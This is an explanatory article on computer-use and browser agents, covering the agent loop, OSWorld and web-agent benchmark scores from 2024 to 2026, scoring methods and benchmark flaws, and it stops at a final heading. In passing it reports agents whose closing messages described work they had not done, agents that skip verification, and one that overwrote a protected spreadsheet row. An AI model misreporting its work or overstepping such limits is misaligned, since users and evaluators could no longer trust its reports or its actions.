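# Computer-use and browser agents: how far they have come since 2024 and why they still break

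## What is a computer-use agent, and how does it work?

A computer-use agent is an AI model and surrounding software that together carry out tasks on a computer as a person would, by viewing the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Many agents can also use the command line, a text window where users type instructions to the operating system. A browser agent is a computer-use agent confined to a web browser. The appeal of these agents is mostly practical, because they can use a program through its graphical interface (the windows, buttons, menus and pages that a person sees and clicks) without a special connection to it. Much ordinary software, from expense portals to slide editors, offers its users only this kind of interface.

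The model is usually a large language model that accepts images as well as text. It outputs text, including requests such as "left click at pixel 512, 742", which a separate program called the harness must carry out. OpenAI similarly notes that a model on its own can only propose typed commands. The harness also sends the model screenshots and manages its memory, so a published score measures the model and harness together.

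### The loop, on one small task

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more actions, which may include taking a screenshot. The harness performs them, usually inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps mistakes away from the user's own files), and returns the results. The model then either chooses another action or writes an ordinary text reply, which ends the run. Anthropic calls the repeated part the "agent loop". Google describes the same loop for its own models and adds that an error, a safety block or the user can also stop it.

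OSWorld, a test of short desktop tasks that Xie, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, includes the request "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the test, shows the task starting on a Linux desktop with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint. The table shows one way to complete the task. The steps, the twelve-slide deck and the pixel positions are illustrative.

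| | What the screenshot shows | What the model concludes | What the harness executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slide 1 in the main window; a strip of thumbnails on the left, slides 1 to 5 | The last slides are out of view | Scroll down at (110, 500) |
| 2 | Thumbnails 8 to 12, nothing below 12 | Slides 11 and 12 are the last two; start with 11 | Click (110, 640) |
| 3 | A coloured border around slide 11 | Add slide 12 to the selection | Shift+click (110, 780) |
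| 4 | Borders around both slides | A menu should offer duplication | Right-click (110, 780) |
| 5 | A menu with the entry "Duplicate Slide" | Choose it | Click (190, 610) |
| 6 | Fourteen slides; 13 and 14 look like 11 and 12 | The copies exist; save the file | Press Ctrl+S |
| 7 | A box asking whether to keep the PowerPoint format | Keep it, since the user asked for no change | Click (900, 560) |
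| 8 | The box has gone | Nothing is left to do | Nothing; the model writes a closing message |

Seven actions is close to typical. Epoch AI estimates that the median OSWorld task requires a minimum of six, counting clicks, key presses and text entries.

Every row requires at least one call to a large model. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents' speed, found that calls for planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of total running time. Newer harnesses save some of this time by letting the model send several actions at once, which Anthropic calls a batch action. The clicks on slides 11 and 12 could be sent together this way, but the model would then choose the Shift+click without first checking where the plain click landed. Anthropic tells developers to halt a batch at the first failure, but the harness counts a click on the wrong slide as a success.

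### What the agent sees

A screenshot is the most general kind of observation, because any program with a graphical interface can appear in one. The model must then turn an intention such as "choose Duplicate Slide" into the right element or coordinates on the screen, a problem called grounding. Menu entries are small and close together, so an error of a few pixels could select the neighbouring command. Leading models were poor at grounding until late 2024. When Anthropic released a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it could reliably give the coordinates of a point on a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not.

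Accurate clicking also depends on the harness. If it shrinks the screenshot to half its width and height before sending it to the model, it must double the coordinates the model returns, or clicks will miss. Anthropic provides a zoom action that lets the model inspect a region at full resolution when file names or button labels are too small to read. Some developers use two models, one to plan the next move and another, called the grounder, to find where to click. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page calls this an agentic framework.

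Instead of a screenshot, an agent can read the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the elements on display that operating systems and browsers generate for aids such as screen readers. The tree gives each element's type (button, checkbox, paragraph), current state and position, so the agent can look up where a button is instead of judging it from an image. This helped a good deal in 2024, when Xie and colleagues got their best result, 12.24% of tasks completed, from GPT-4 reading the tree alone, while no model working from screenshots alone exceeded 5.80%. But the raw tree usually ran to over a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the harness had to filter it heavily, and some programs support it badly or not at all. Xie and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the harness draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and the model picks a number. They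 expected plain screenshots to be the right set-up in the long run. Every model tested in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a separate and much longer test from the same laboratory, worked from screenshots.

An agent working in a browser can also read the page's code, which contains the text of links and the names of form fields whether or not they are in view. Anthropic offers a browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself, and OpenAI offers developers two methods, one that uses screenshots and one that uses page text and controls.

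### How the agent acts

Anthropic's desktop tool has 17 actions, which cover dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations, waiting, taking screenshots, zooming and several kinds of click. With these, an agent can in principle do anything a person could do at the same computer. The command line is a separate channel, where a single command may rename a thousand files. Tool calls are a third channel, in which the model calls a named function that a program exposes, such as one that returns tomorrow's calendar entries, without needing to open a window.

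Combining the graphical interface with the command line helps because each suits different work. Another OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. This is tedious and easy to get wrong with a mouse, but a short script does it at once. Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a command line and that in a further 30% scripts can replace much of the clicking. Scripts are poor, however, at telling whether a picture looks right. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes real computer work as divided in a similar way, with the graphical interface used to inspect what is visible and the command line used for precise or bulk operations on the same files. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) supports both, running mouse and keyboard actions and typed commands inside one virtual machine. Even when a harness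 offers only a mouse and keyboard, an agent can open a terminal window and type commands into it.

Computer-use agents mix several kinds of action. Across the agents that *OSWorld 2.0* analysed, clicks made up 27.4% of actions, terminal commands 24.7%, keyboard shortcuts 14.0% and waiting 13.9%. The mix varies a lot between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct program interfaces, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and about 37% on the graphical interface. These profiles come from one run per model, so they describe the models' habits but don't show which habits are better. Bypassing the graphical interface can also cause errors. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row.

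### What the screen leaves out

In row 6 of the table, the screen shows fourteen slides, but the file on disk still has twelve until the agent saves. Researchers account for this difference by treating the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, *s* is the full state of the machine, including its files and databases. At step *i* the agent gets an observation *oᵢ* = Ω(*sᵢ₋₁*), where Ω is the function that turns the state into a screenshot, leaving out most of it. The agent chooses an action *aᵢ* from the instruction, the observation and its history, without access to *s* itself. The action then produces a new state, *sᵢ* = T(*sᵢ₋₁*, *aᵢ*). This new state can include changes that the agent can't see, and their consequences may not appear on the screen until much later, if at all.

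Agents also work from an incomplete history. Screenshots take up a lot of a model's limited working memory, so most harnesses keep only the latest ones. The original OSWorld experiments kept three rounds of observation and action, while Hu and colleagues kept 20 screenshots. If an agent misreads an amount on a receipt at step 5 and types it into a spreadsheet, the image of the receipt has dropped out of memory by step 30. The wrong amount is still in the spreadsheet, and later steps may build on it. The agent can reopen the receipt, but only if something prompts it to. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after each step.

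Checking uses up steps, which are limited. The step budget is the maximum number of steps an agent may take on a task, and it keeps a stuck agent from running and costing money forever. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps, and *OSWorld 2.0* tested budgets of 150, 300 and 500. When an agent batches actions, one step can include several of them. Under the 500-step budget, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 597 tool calls but only 161 steps, so that limit applies to rounds of the loop, not individual tool calls.

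### How testers score an attempt

On OSWorld, a program inspects the machine after the agent stops. For an office document, it might compare the saved file with a reference copy. Only the result counts, so a script that produced the right fourteen slides would earn the same credit as the clicks above. Other tests also grade the trajectory, the full record of what an agent saw and did during one attempt. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of WeaveBench, whose automated judge inspects screenshots, logs and action traces as well as files.

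For longer tasks, testers have to decide how to score work that is almost finished. For example, a user might ask an agent to enter the six invoices in their inbox into a budget sheet, then send the accountant a PDF of it. A checker might give equal weight to ten checkpoints: six correct amounts, a correct total, a PDF in the right folder, a message sent to the accountant, and the PDF attached to that message. If the agent does everything except attach the file, its partial score is 90%. It scores 0% under binary completion, which gives credit only when every requirement is met. The accountant would probably agree with the binary score, since the PDF never arrived.

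*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore new software to improve themselves, writes both measures out for a set of *N* tasks, where *sᵢ* here means the score on task *i*, between 0 and 1:

Partial = 100 × (*s₁* + … + *s_N*) / *N*

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*

Checkpoints need not count equally. Hu and colleagues weight each criterion and divide the weight earned by the total weight, though their binary rule still requires an agent to meet every criterion. *OSWorld 2.0* has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, so an agent has many chances to miss one. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in November 2026, the top entry, Claude Opus 5, had a partial score of 77.67% and a binary completion rate of 44.33%. These figures imply that it earned about 60% of the credit, on average, on the tasks it failed to finish.

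Some results count several attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* attempts, so an agent that fails twice and succeeds once counts as solving the task under pass@3. If an agent had a 30% chance on every attempt and the attempts were independent, its pass@3 would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. An agent's attempts at the same task are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real gain should be smaller. Outside a test, a user would also have to recognise which attempt had worked, and would not have a fresh machine for each one.

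The best result on OSWorld rose from about 12% in 2024 to 90.2% in August 2026 on the repaired version of the test, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The people whom Xie and colleagues tested on the original version scored 72.36%. Some people who follow these scores see the rise as growing general competence with computers. Others think the competence is shallow, because on long tasks agents click and code well enough but drop instructions, miss messages and submit work without checking it.

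## How fast did scores rise between 2024 and 2026?

The record starts with WebArena, a 2023 test of 812 tasks on self-contained copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The usually quoted scores are about 14% for the best GPT-4 agent and about 78% for people. In April 2024 Xie and colleagues introduced OSWorld, which tests agents on the whole desktop, and found a similar gap, with 12.24% for the best agent and 72.36% for people. OSWorld has since provided the closest thing to a continuous record, although its developers replaced the test partway through.

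### Short desktop tasks

Anthropic released computer use with a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. In accounts of the launch, the model's OSWorld score is usually given as 14.9%, or 22% with more steps. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended*, a page that collects published scores, lists only the higher figure. OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent, in January 2025, and the usual figure for its underlying model is 38.1%.

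Both companies had tested their own models. When the OSWorld team ran Operator's model on the repaired test, it completed 31.3% of tasks with a limit of 50 steps and 30.5% with a limit of 100, according to Yutori, which reproduces the team's results. The repairs, the harness and the step limit could each explain some of the difference, but it is hard to say how much.

OSWorld-Verified replaced the original OSWorld on 28 July 2025, fixing tasks that users had reported as faulty. To appear on its verified leaderboard, a developer normally gives the OSWorld team an agent to run, though trusted institutions may send monitoring data and trajectories instead. Scores from before and after that date therefore differ both in the tasks and in who vouches for the results.

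| Date | Agent | Test version | Step budget | Score | Who ran or verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | OSWorld | 15 | 12.24% | Xie and colleagues |
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld | – | 14.9%, or 22% with more steps | Anthropic |
| Jan 2025 | Operator | OSWorld | – | 38.1% | OpenAI |
| 28 Jul 2025 | OSWorld-Verified replaces OSWorld | | | | |
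| Jul 2025 | Operator's model, re-run | Verified | 50 | 31.3% | OSWorld team |
| Jul 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 50 | 35.8% | OSWorld team |
| Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 50 | 43.9% | OSWorld team |
| Aug 2025 | CoACT-1 (framework) | Verified | 150 | 60.8% | OSWorld team |
| Oct 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten | Verified | 100 | 69.9% | OSWorld team |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 100 | 62.9% | OSWorld team |
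| Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of ten | Verified | 100 | 72.6% | OSWorld team |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Verified | – | 72.7% | Anthropic |
| Feb 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Opus 4.5 (framework) | Verified | 100 | 74.5% | OSWorld team |
| Apr 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | Verified | 100 | 80.4% | OSWorld team |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 100 | 83.5% | Anthropic |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent (framework) | Verified | 100 | 90.2% | OSWorld team |
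| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 100 | 86.0% | OSWorld team |

A dash means the usual sources for the score don't give the budget. For verified results, the date is the one on the team's leaderboard, which can be months after the model's release. For example, Claude Fable 5 has a verified run dated 1 August 2026, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, its report on pre-release testing, is dated 9 June.

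GPT-4 scored 12.24% with access to the accessibility tree, while Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a verified run that used neither the tree nor a separate channel for code. A closer comparison for Fable 5 is 5.80%, the best result from screenshots alone in the same experiments as GPT-4's, which makes the rise larger. But the agents in those experiments had only 15 steps, and Fable 5 had 100. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the repaired tasks with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. So even with the 15-step limit, scores had risen several times over within eighteen months.

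The Claude models give the clearest view of the pace, because the OSWorld team tested several of them with the same 100-step limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% in its February 2025 version, Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 scored 62.9%, and Fable 5 from June 2026 scored 86.0%. Scores rose by about 3.7 points a month over the first interval and 2.8 over the second. The share of tasks the models failed fell by 42% in the first interval, from 64.4% to 37.1%, and by 62% in the second, to 14.0%. I would not read much into the slower monthly gain in points, because there are fewer points left to gain as a score nears 100, and because the second interval compares a Sonnet model with a different and larger product.

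### When did agents pass the human baseline?

The answer depends on whether an agent can make several attempts at a task and submit one. Agent S3, a framework from the company Simular, has the first verified score above 72.36%, dated 11 December 2025. It scored 72.6% by making ten attempts at each task and selecting one to submit. With a single attempt per task, Agent S3 running Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% over five runs.

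Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. LLM Stats lists it at 72.7% on Xie and colleagues' OSWorld test. Anthropic corrected the model's *System Card* (2026) to specify that the score was on OSWorld-Verified.

Anthropic dates that correction 6 February. The model's margin over the human baseline was 0.34 points, or about one task.

Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5%, just above the baseline, while the OSWorld team's run in March 2026 put it at 72.1%, just below. Margins this small mean little, since most verified entries come from a single run and the two runs of Holo3, a specialised model from H Company, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. HIPPO Agent, a framework from Lenovo, was the first verified single-attempt system to pass the baseline, on 25 February. Models working without a framework or extra channels followed on 20 April, when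 Holo3 (80.4%) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (73.1%) were added to the leaderboard. By early June, models from Alibaba and MiniMax had also passed the baseline.

Scores then bunched near the top. R&D World (2026) collected the companies' own figures, which were 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 (revised from the 83.5% in the table), 85.0% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Steel.dev, which tracks published results, Fable 5's figure came from five runs on Anthropic's own revised harness. The OSWorld team's score for the same model was 86.0%, a much smaller gap than the one between Operator's two scores. Claude Opus 5, a later model than Fable 5, scored 83.4% in its verified run. By then, scores on the short test no longer reliably distinguished newer models from older ones.

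### Live websites

Less data is available for live websites. Online-Mind2Web, a 2025 test, has 300 tasks on 136 real sites. Its most often quoted scores are about 61% for Operator in spring 2025, when several other agents scored about 30%, and about 69% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use that October. These scores are weaker evidence of a trend than the OSWorld scores because real sites change their pages and block automated visitors, so two agents tested six months apart may not have faced the same tasks.

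### Long workflows

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026. When Mengqi Yuan, one of its developers, presented it that September, she said the older test was "nearly saturated." The best configuration, Opus 4.8 with batched actions and 500 steps, fully completed 20.6% of the new test's long workflows. That is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on short tasks in October 2024.

Models with similar scores on the old test were also further apart on the new one. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, about eight points behind Opus 4.8. In the first results for *OSWorld 2.0*, it completed 4.6% of the workflows, less than a quarter as many as Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3%.

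Later results come mostly from the companies selling the agents. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) recorded on 3 September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Cost may be part of the reason, since running Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks. Snorkel AI and Simular have also published runs, but both helped develop the benchmark, and Simular also sells an agent.

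The table below combines these results, most of which are from Steel.dev's listing. The June and August versions differ in both tasks and grading. "Offline" means a subset of the tasks, 82 of the 108 according to *RSIAgent*.

| Agent | Partial score | Binary completion | Version of the test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | – | not stated | OpenAI |
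| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.72% | 27.34% | not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.57% | – | before August | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.31% | 31.43% | not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | not stated | Simular |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | August | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | August, offline | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | August, offline | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | August, offline | Google |
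| Claude Fable 5 | 72.9% | 36.1% | August, with further fixes | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 39.6% | August, with further fixes | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August, with further fixes | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.67% | 44.33% | leaderboard of November 2026 | Snorkel AI |

A dash marks a run with no listed binary score. All scores from Opus 4.8 onwards date from June to November 2026.

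Binary completion appears to have more than doubled in five months, from 20.6% to 44.33%, but about 13 of the 24 points gained since June separate two results for the same model. The table has three binary scores for Opus 5, and both the lowest (31.43%) and the highest (44.33%) come from Snorkel AI. Changes to the tasks, the grading or the set-up must explain that difference, along with some luck. Opus 4.8 might also score higher under the later conditions.

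Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of how much the changes to the test raised scores. Before the August release, it reported partial scores of 66.1% for Fable 5 and 70.57% for Opus 5. It got 72.9% and 75.4% on the August version, with further fixes to task set-up and grading scripts that it had reported to the developers. The changes therefore raised Fable 5's score by about seven points and Opus 5's by about five. Fable 5.1, the next model in the table, beat Opus 5 by only 2.5 points under the same conditions. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing the new scores with those on earlier versions.

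Reported scores for Fable 5.1 also differ. The summary of Yuan's talk gives a binary completion rate above 45%, while Anthropic reports 41.7%. Anthropic's figure is safer to use because it averages five runs and is published with the settings. It may be a little low, since the model scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened.

### Are the headline scores completion rates?

Simular's Sai fully completed 28.25% of the long workflows in OSWorld 2.0. Its score of 73% is the average share of the available credit it earned on each workflow. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) called the 73% a "success rate" and inferred that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human intervention. Several launch announcements and news reports gave the impression that agents had gone from finishing 20.6% of long workflows in June to finishing between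 62% and 73%.

The other headline figures are also partial scores, though the evidence varies. Meta published both partial and binary scores for Muse Spark 1.3. OpenAI gave no binary score for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its 62.6% almost exactly matches the partial score in Snorkel AI's run, where the model completed 27.34% of the tasks.

Opus 5's 70.57% is probably a partial score, although Anthropic described it as a "first-attempt success rate". On the August version, Anthropic reported a partial score of 75.4% and a binary rate of 39.6% for the same model. If the earlier 70.57% were a binary rate, that rate would have fallen 31 points on the August version, which seems unlikely given the model's high partial score there. Steel.dev also labels the earlier figure as partial.

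It seems safe to treat the scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon as partial scores. Steel.dev's labels support this, as does OpenAI's launch table for Astra, which gives Opus 5 a score of 70.2% on the same offline subset. That is in line with Opus 5's partial scores elsewhere and far above any of its binary scores. However, the missing binary rates can't be reliably estimated from partial scores. In Snorkel AI's run, Sai's partial score was almost five points higher than Opus 5's, yet Sai completed fewer tasks.

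The three offline scores have other caveats. OpenAI ran its agents with simulated response delays and reported Astra's best result across reasoning effort levels. Google reported the best of three runs, while Anthropic averaged five. Steel.dev calculated GPT-6.1 Sol's score from OpenAI's statement that it was 2.1 points below Astra's. These choices could easily account for differences of two or three points between the models.

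The trackers differ on which measure to put first. Epoch AI charts binary completion. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, which it says distinguishes them better, and lists the binary rate beside it when available. Epoch AI's choice is more useful for a user who wants to hand over a whole task.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put it 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a different test of professional work. That lead can't be converted into an OSWorld 2.0 score. Opus 5 still held first place on Snorkel AI's leaderboard that month, even though Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra had been released.

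### How did the record compare with AI 2027?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, included a forecast for OSWorld, usually quoted as 65% by mid-2025, up from Operator's 38%.

Scores rose quickly that summer but fell short of the forecast. At the end of July 2025, the best verified result was 56.0%, from an earlier version of Simular's framework running OpenAI's o3 model. The best model without a framework, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%. The forecast concerned the original OSWorld, which the developers replaced that same month, so one could dispute which test to judge it by.

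On the repaired test, Agent S3 passed 65% on 4 October by choosing among ten attempts, and on 11 December with one attempt. The forecast was therefore three months late if ten attempts are allowed and five if they are not. The scenario expected the rise within about five months of Operator's launch, but it took between eight and eleven. The forecasters graded their own predictions in early 2026 and reportedly found that progress on the quantitative ones had averaged about two-thirds of the forecast pace, which would make progress on OSWorld somewhat slower than that average.

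## What does a high score on these tests show?

Xie and colleagues based most of OSWorld's 369 tasks on requests or instructions they found online, in forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, how-to sites, video tutorials and courses. They favoured material with many views or votes, and took 84 tasks from earlier tests. In one task, the agent must clear any cookies that Amazon has saved. In another, it must copy a worksheet, put the copy in front of "Sheet 2" and add "(Backup)" to its name. Every task runs on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, mostly in free programs such as LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Only 101 tasks need more than one program.

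Nine of the paper's authors, all computer science students, spent about 1,800 hours building and double-checking the tasks. Two other authors reviewed each task for feasibility and ambiguity, and two who had not prepared it then tried to complete it. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible because they ask for a feature the program lacks, and an agent earns credit on them by declaring the task infeasible. An agent that declared every task infeasible would score about 8%, more than any agent working from screenshots alone scored in the paper's experiments.

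### Who set the human baseline?

The people who scored 72.36% were also computer science students. They had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or used the programs. Half of the tasks took them less than 112 seconds, though a good number took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI suspects they spent much of this longer time learning unfamiliar software. Passing 72.36% therefore means doing better than a capable newcomer to the software. Someone who edits images in GIMP every day would presumably score higher on the GIMP tasks and finish them sooner.

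The students' failures are also hard to interpret. Some were probably due to lack of skill or patience, and others to unclear instructions or a faulty checking program. The students took the original test, before the 2025 repairs. If 10% of its tasks had been impossible to pass for technical reasons, the highest possible score would have been 90%, and the students' 72.36% would mean they passed about 80% of the workable tasks. Human scores also vary with the people and tasks sampled. Testers working under the same conditions scored 88% on 100 WebArena tasks, compared with the usual human figure of about 78%.

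### What did the repairs fix?

Epoch AI concluded that a near-perfect score on OSWorld would mean that an agent can do simple, realistic tasks in popular open-source programs on Linux. Only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. Most are small parts of a larger job, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark after the July 2025 repairs, when the best agents were scoring almost 70%. One reviewer classified every task, and a second checked a random sample.

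A high score also does not necessarily show skill with the graphical interface, since nearly half of the tasks require little or no use of it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download a package for editing spreadsheets by script, even though its harness had no separate tool for running code.

On many tasks, the reviewers thought the hardest part by far was working out what the instruction meant. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on some slides the box belongs to a group. One reviewer thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. Guessing well is useful in an assistant, but an agent that knows the program perfectly can still guess wrong.

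About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the checking program expected 24.93 where the reviewers calculated 25.27. A car-hire task failed agents that didn't set the pick-up time to noon, which the instruction never mentioned. Other checks were too lenient. An agent asked to zoom out of an oversized spreadsheet "a little bit" would pass even if it shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10%. Changes to live websites can also make tasks harder or impossible, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live sites.

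These faults remained after the July release, which revised most of the instructions and checking programs. The release dealt with many earlier complaints, but the tasks were still short and agents could still use scripts instead of clicking. The developers have since changed about another 10% of the instructions. This may have removed some of the errors that Epoch AI counted, but it also makes scores from different months harder to compare.

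The error rate matters most for the newest scores. If about a tenth of the tasks are still faulty, the 90.2% record from 2026 is close to the highest score an agent could get by doing the work correctly. The limit isn't exact, because agents can pass lenient checks with poor work.

### Do the scores carry over to other desktop tasks?

*OSWorld-Pro*, a paper by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2026), introduces 305 new tasks with 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can reach only after completing the ones before. The average task involves 3.45 programs, against 1.34 in OSWorld, and some tasks run on less common versions of Linux with different desktops. People spent over 5,000 hours labelling sample runs step by step, and the researchers used these labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with the human verdict on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with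 95.6% for a second human reviewer. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, so the final score relies on people's decisions about which subgoals were feasible.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal on 75.7% of these tasks and scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. The eight-point gap means little because both the tasks and the scoring differ. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified but only 28.9% on these tasks. It completed 10.1% of the tasks with less common versions of Linux and other desktops, while Opus 5 completed 74.7%.

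M3's OSWorld score does not look like a fluke. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the model scored 69.6% or 75.6%, depending on its reasoning setting, on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks. A more likely explanation is that its training data came mostly from Ubuntu's standard desktop, as the NVIDIA researchers suggest for open models in general. So two agents eight points apart on OSWorld can differ greatly in how well they handle an unfamiliar computer.

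Reviewing the agent's steps also revealed unnecessary actions that a check of the finished file would miss. In one task, Opus 5 reached every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to any of them.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users choose the tasks. A user typed a request, and two unnamed agents attempted it on identical machines. The user then marked each result correct or incorrect and picked the better agent. After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second, each with about 52% of its attempts marked correct.

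Some of the arena rankings were the reverse of those on standard tests. CoACT-1, a framework that mixes code with mouse and keyboard actions, had beaten Claude Sonnet 4 by 17 points on OSWorld-Verified. In the arena it came fifth, with 41.8% of attempts correct. It received only 110 votes, so its exact place is uncertain, but its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 had disappeared. The researchers found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or misused it on users' tasks. They also split 1,000 of the tasks by similarity to OSWorld's. UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained for computer use, ranked higher on the tasks that were more like OSWorld's, as one would expect if its developers had fitted it to that kind of task.

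Sonnet 4, however, had a higher success rate on users' tasks in the arena than on OSWorld-Verified, where it scored 43.9%. The arena results are better evidence that how agents rank depends on the tasks than that OSWorld inflates all scores.

### How far did human checks lower the claims for web agents?

In early 2025, WebVoyager was the standard test on live websites. The developers of OpenAI's Operator and of Browser Use, an open-source harness, had claimed success rates close to 90% on it. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted that the test was hard enough. They wrote a crude agent that could only search Google and look for the answer on a page from the results, and it solved 51% of a 100-task sample. WebVoyager's automatic judge was also weak, because it read the agent's closing message, which sometimes described work the agent had not done.

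The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks. Many came from an older collection, and they found that 47% of the 650 tasks they sampled from it were invalid or had outdated solutions. They removed vague tasks and sites that block automated visitors. At least two people labelled every attempt by six agents, using the screenshots and the record of actions, and a third settled disagreements.

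By this standard, Operator succeeded on 61.3% of tasks and Claude 3.7 on 56.3%. Browser Use scored 30.0%, a third of the score its developers had claimed on WebVoyager. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored 30.7%, so after a year of development, Browser Use and two other newer agents had no measurable advantage over it.

False successes in the earlier results explain only part of the drop. The new tasks were also harder, and the researchers told the agents not to use Google. On tasks that a person could finish in five steps or fewer, Claude 3.7 still scored 90.4% and Operator 83.1%, so the earlier claims were roughly right for very short tasks. Operator's most common error was setting the wrong filter or sort order, or failing to set one.

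The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later listed results for newer models on the same 300 tasks. GPT-5 running in SeeAct scored highest, at 42.3%, and Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0%. These results suggest that newer models added about ten points to the scores of harnesses that had reached 30%, but only if the leaderboard's scoring was as strict as the human labelling. Likewise, the 69% usually quoted for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is comparable with the human-labelled scores only if its judge was as strict, since a change of judge can move a score by more than the eight points separating Gemini from Operator.

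### How much depends on the judge?

Xue and colleagues also scored Operator's attempts with an automatic judge they designed. People passed 61.3% of the attempts, while the judge passed 71.8% when it used GPT-4o and 58.3% when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. Fixed rules can differ even more from human judgment. In a set of WebArena attempts by Claude 3.7, people accepted 55.1%, while the test's own rules accepted 30.8%.

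A judge may also be unable to see some of what an agent did. MyPCBench tests agents on a desktop filled with a fictional person's files and records. Officially, GPT-5.5 completed 45.1% of its tasks perfectly. Hu and colleagues report 85.0% for the same model after giving the judge terminal output, tool responses and a log of actions as well as screenshots. They argue that agents like GPT-5.5 tend to use typed commands, which leave few or no screenshots, so a judge that relies on screenshots scores them too low.

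The argument is plausible, but the comparison can't show how large the effect is, because the 85.0% is also a pass@3 score. If GPT-5.5 had a 45.1% chance of success on every task and its attempts were independent, its pass@3 would be 1 − 0.549³, or 83.5%, without any change of judge. If it solved exactly the same tasks each time, extra attempts would add nothing, and the new judge would account for the whole 40-point rise.

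### Would the agent succeed again?

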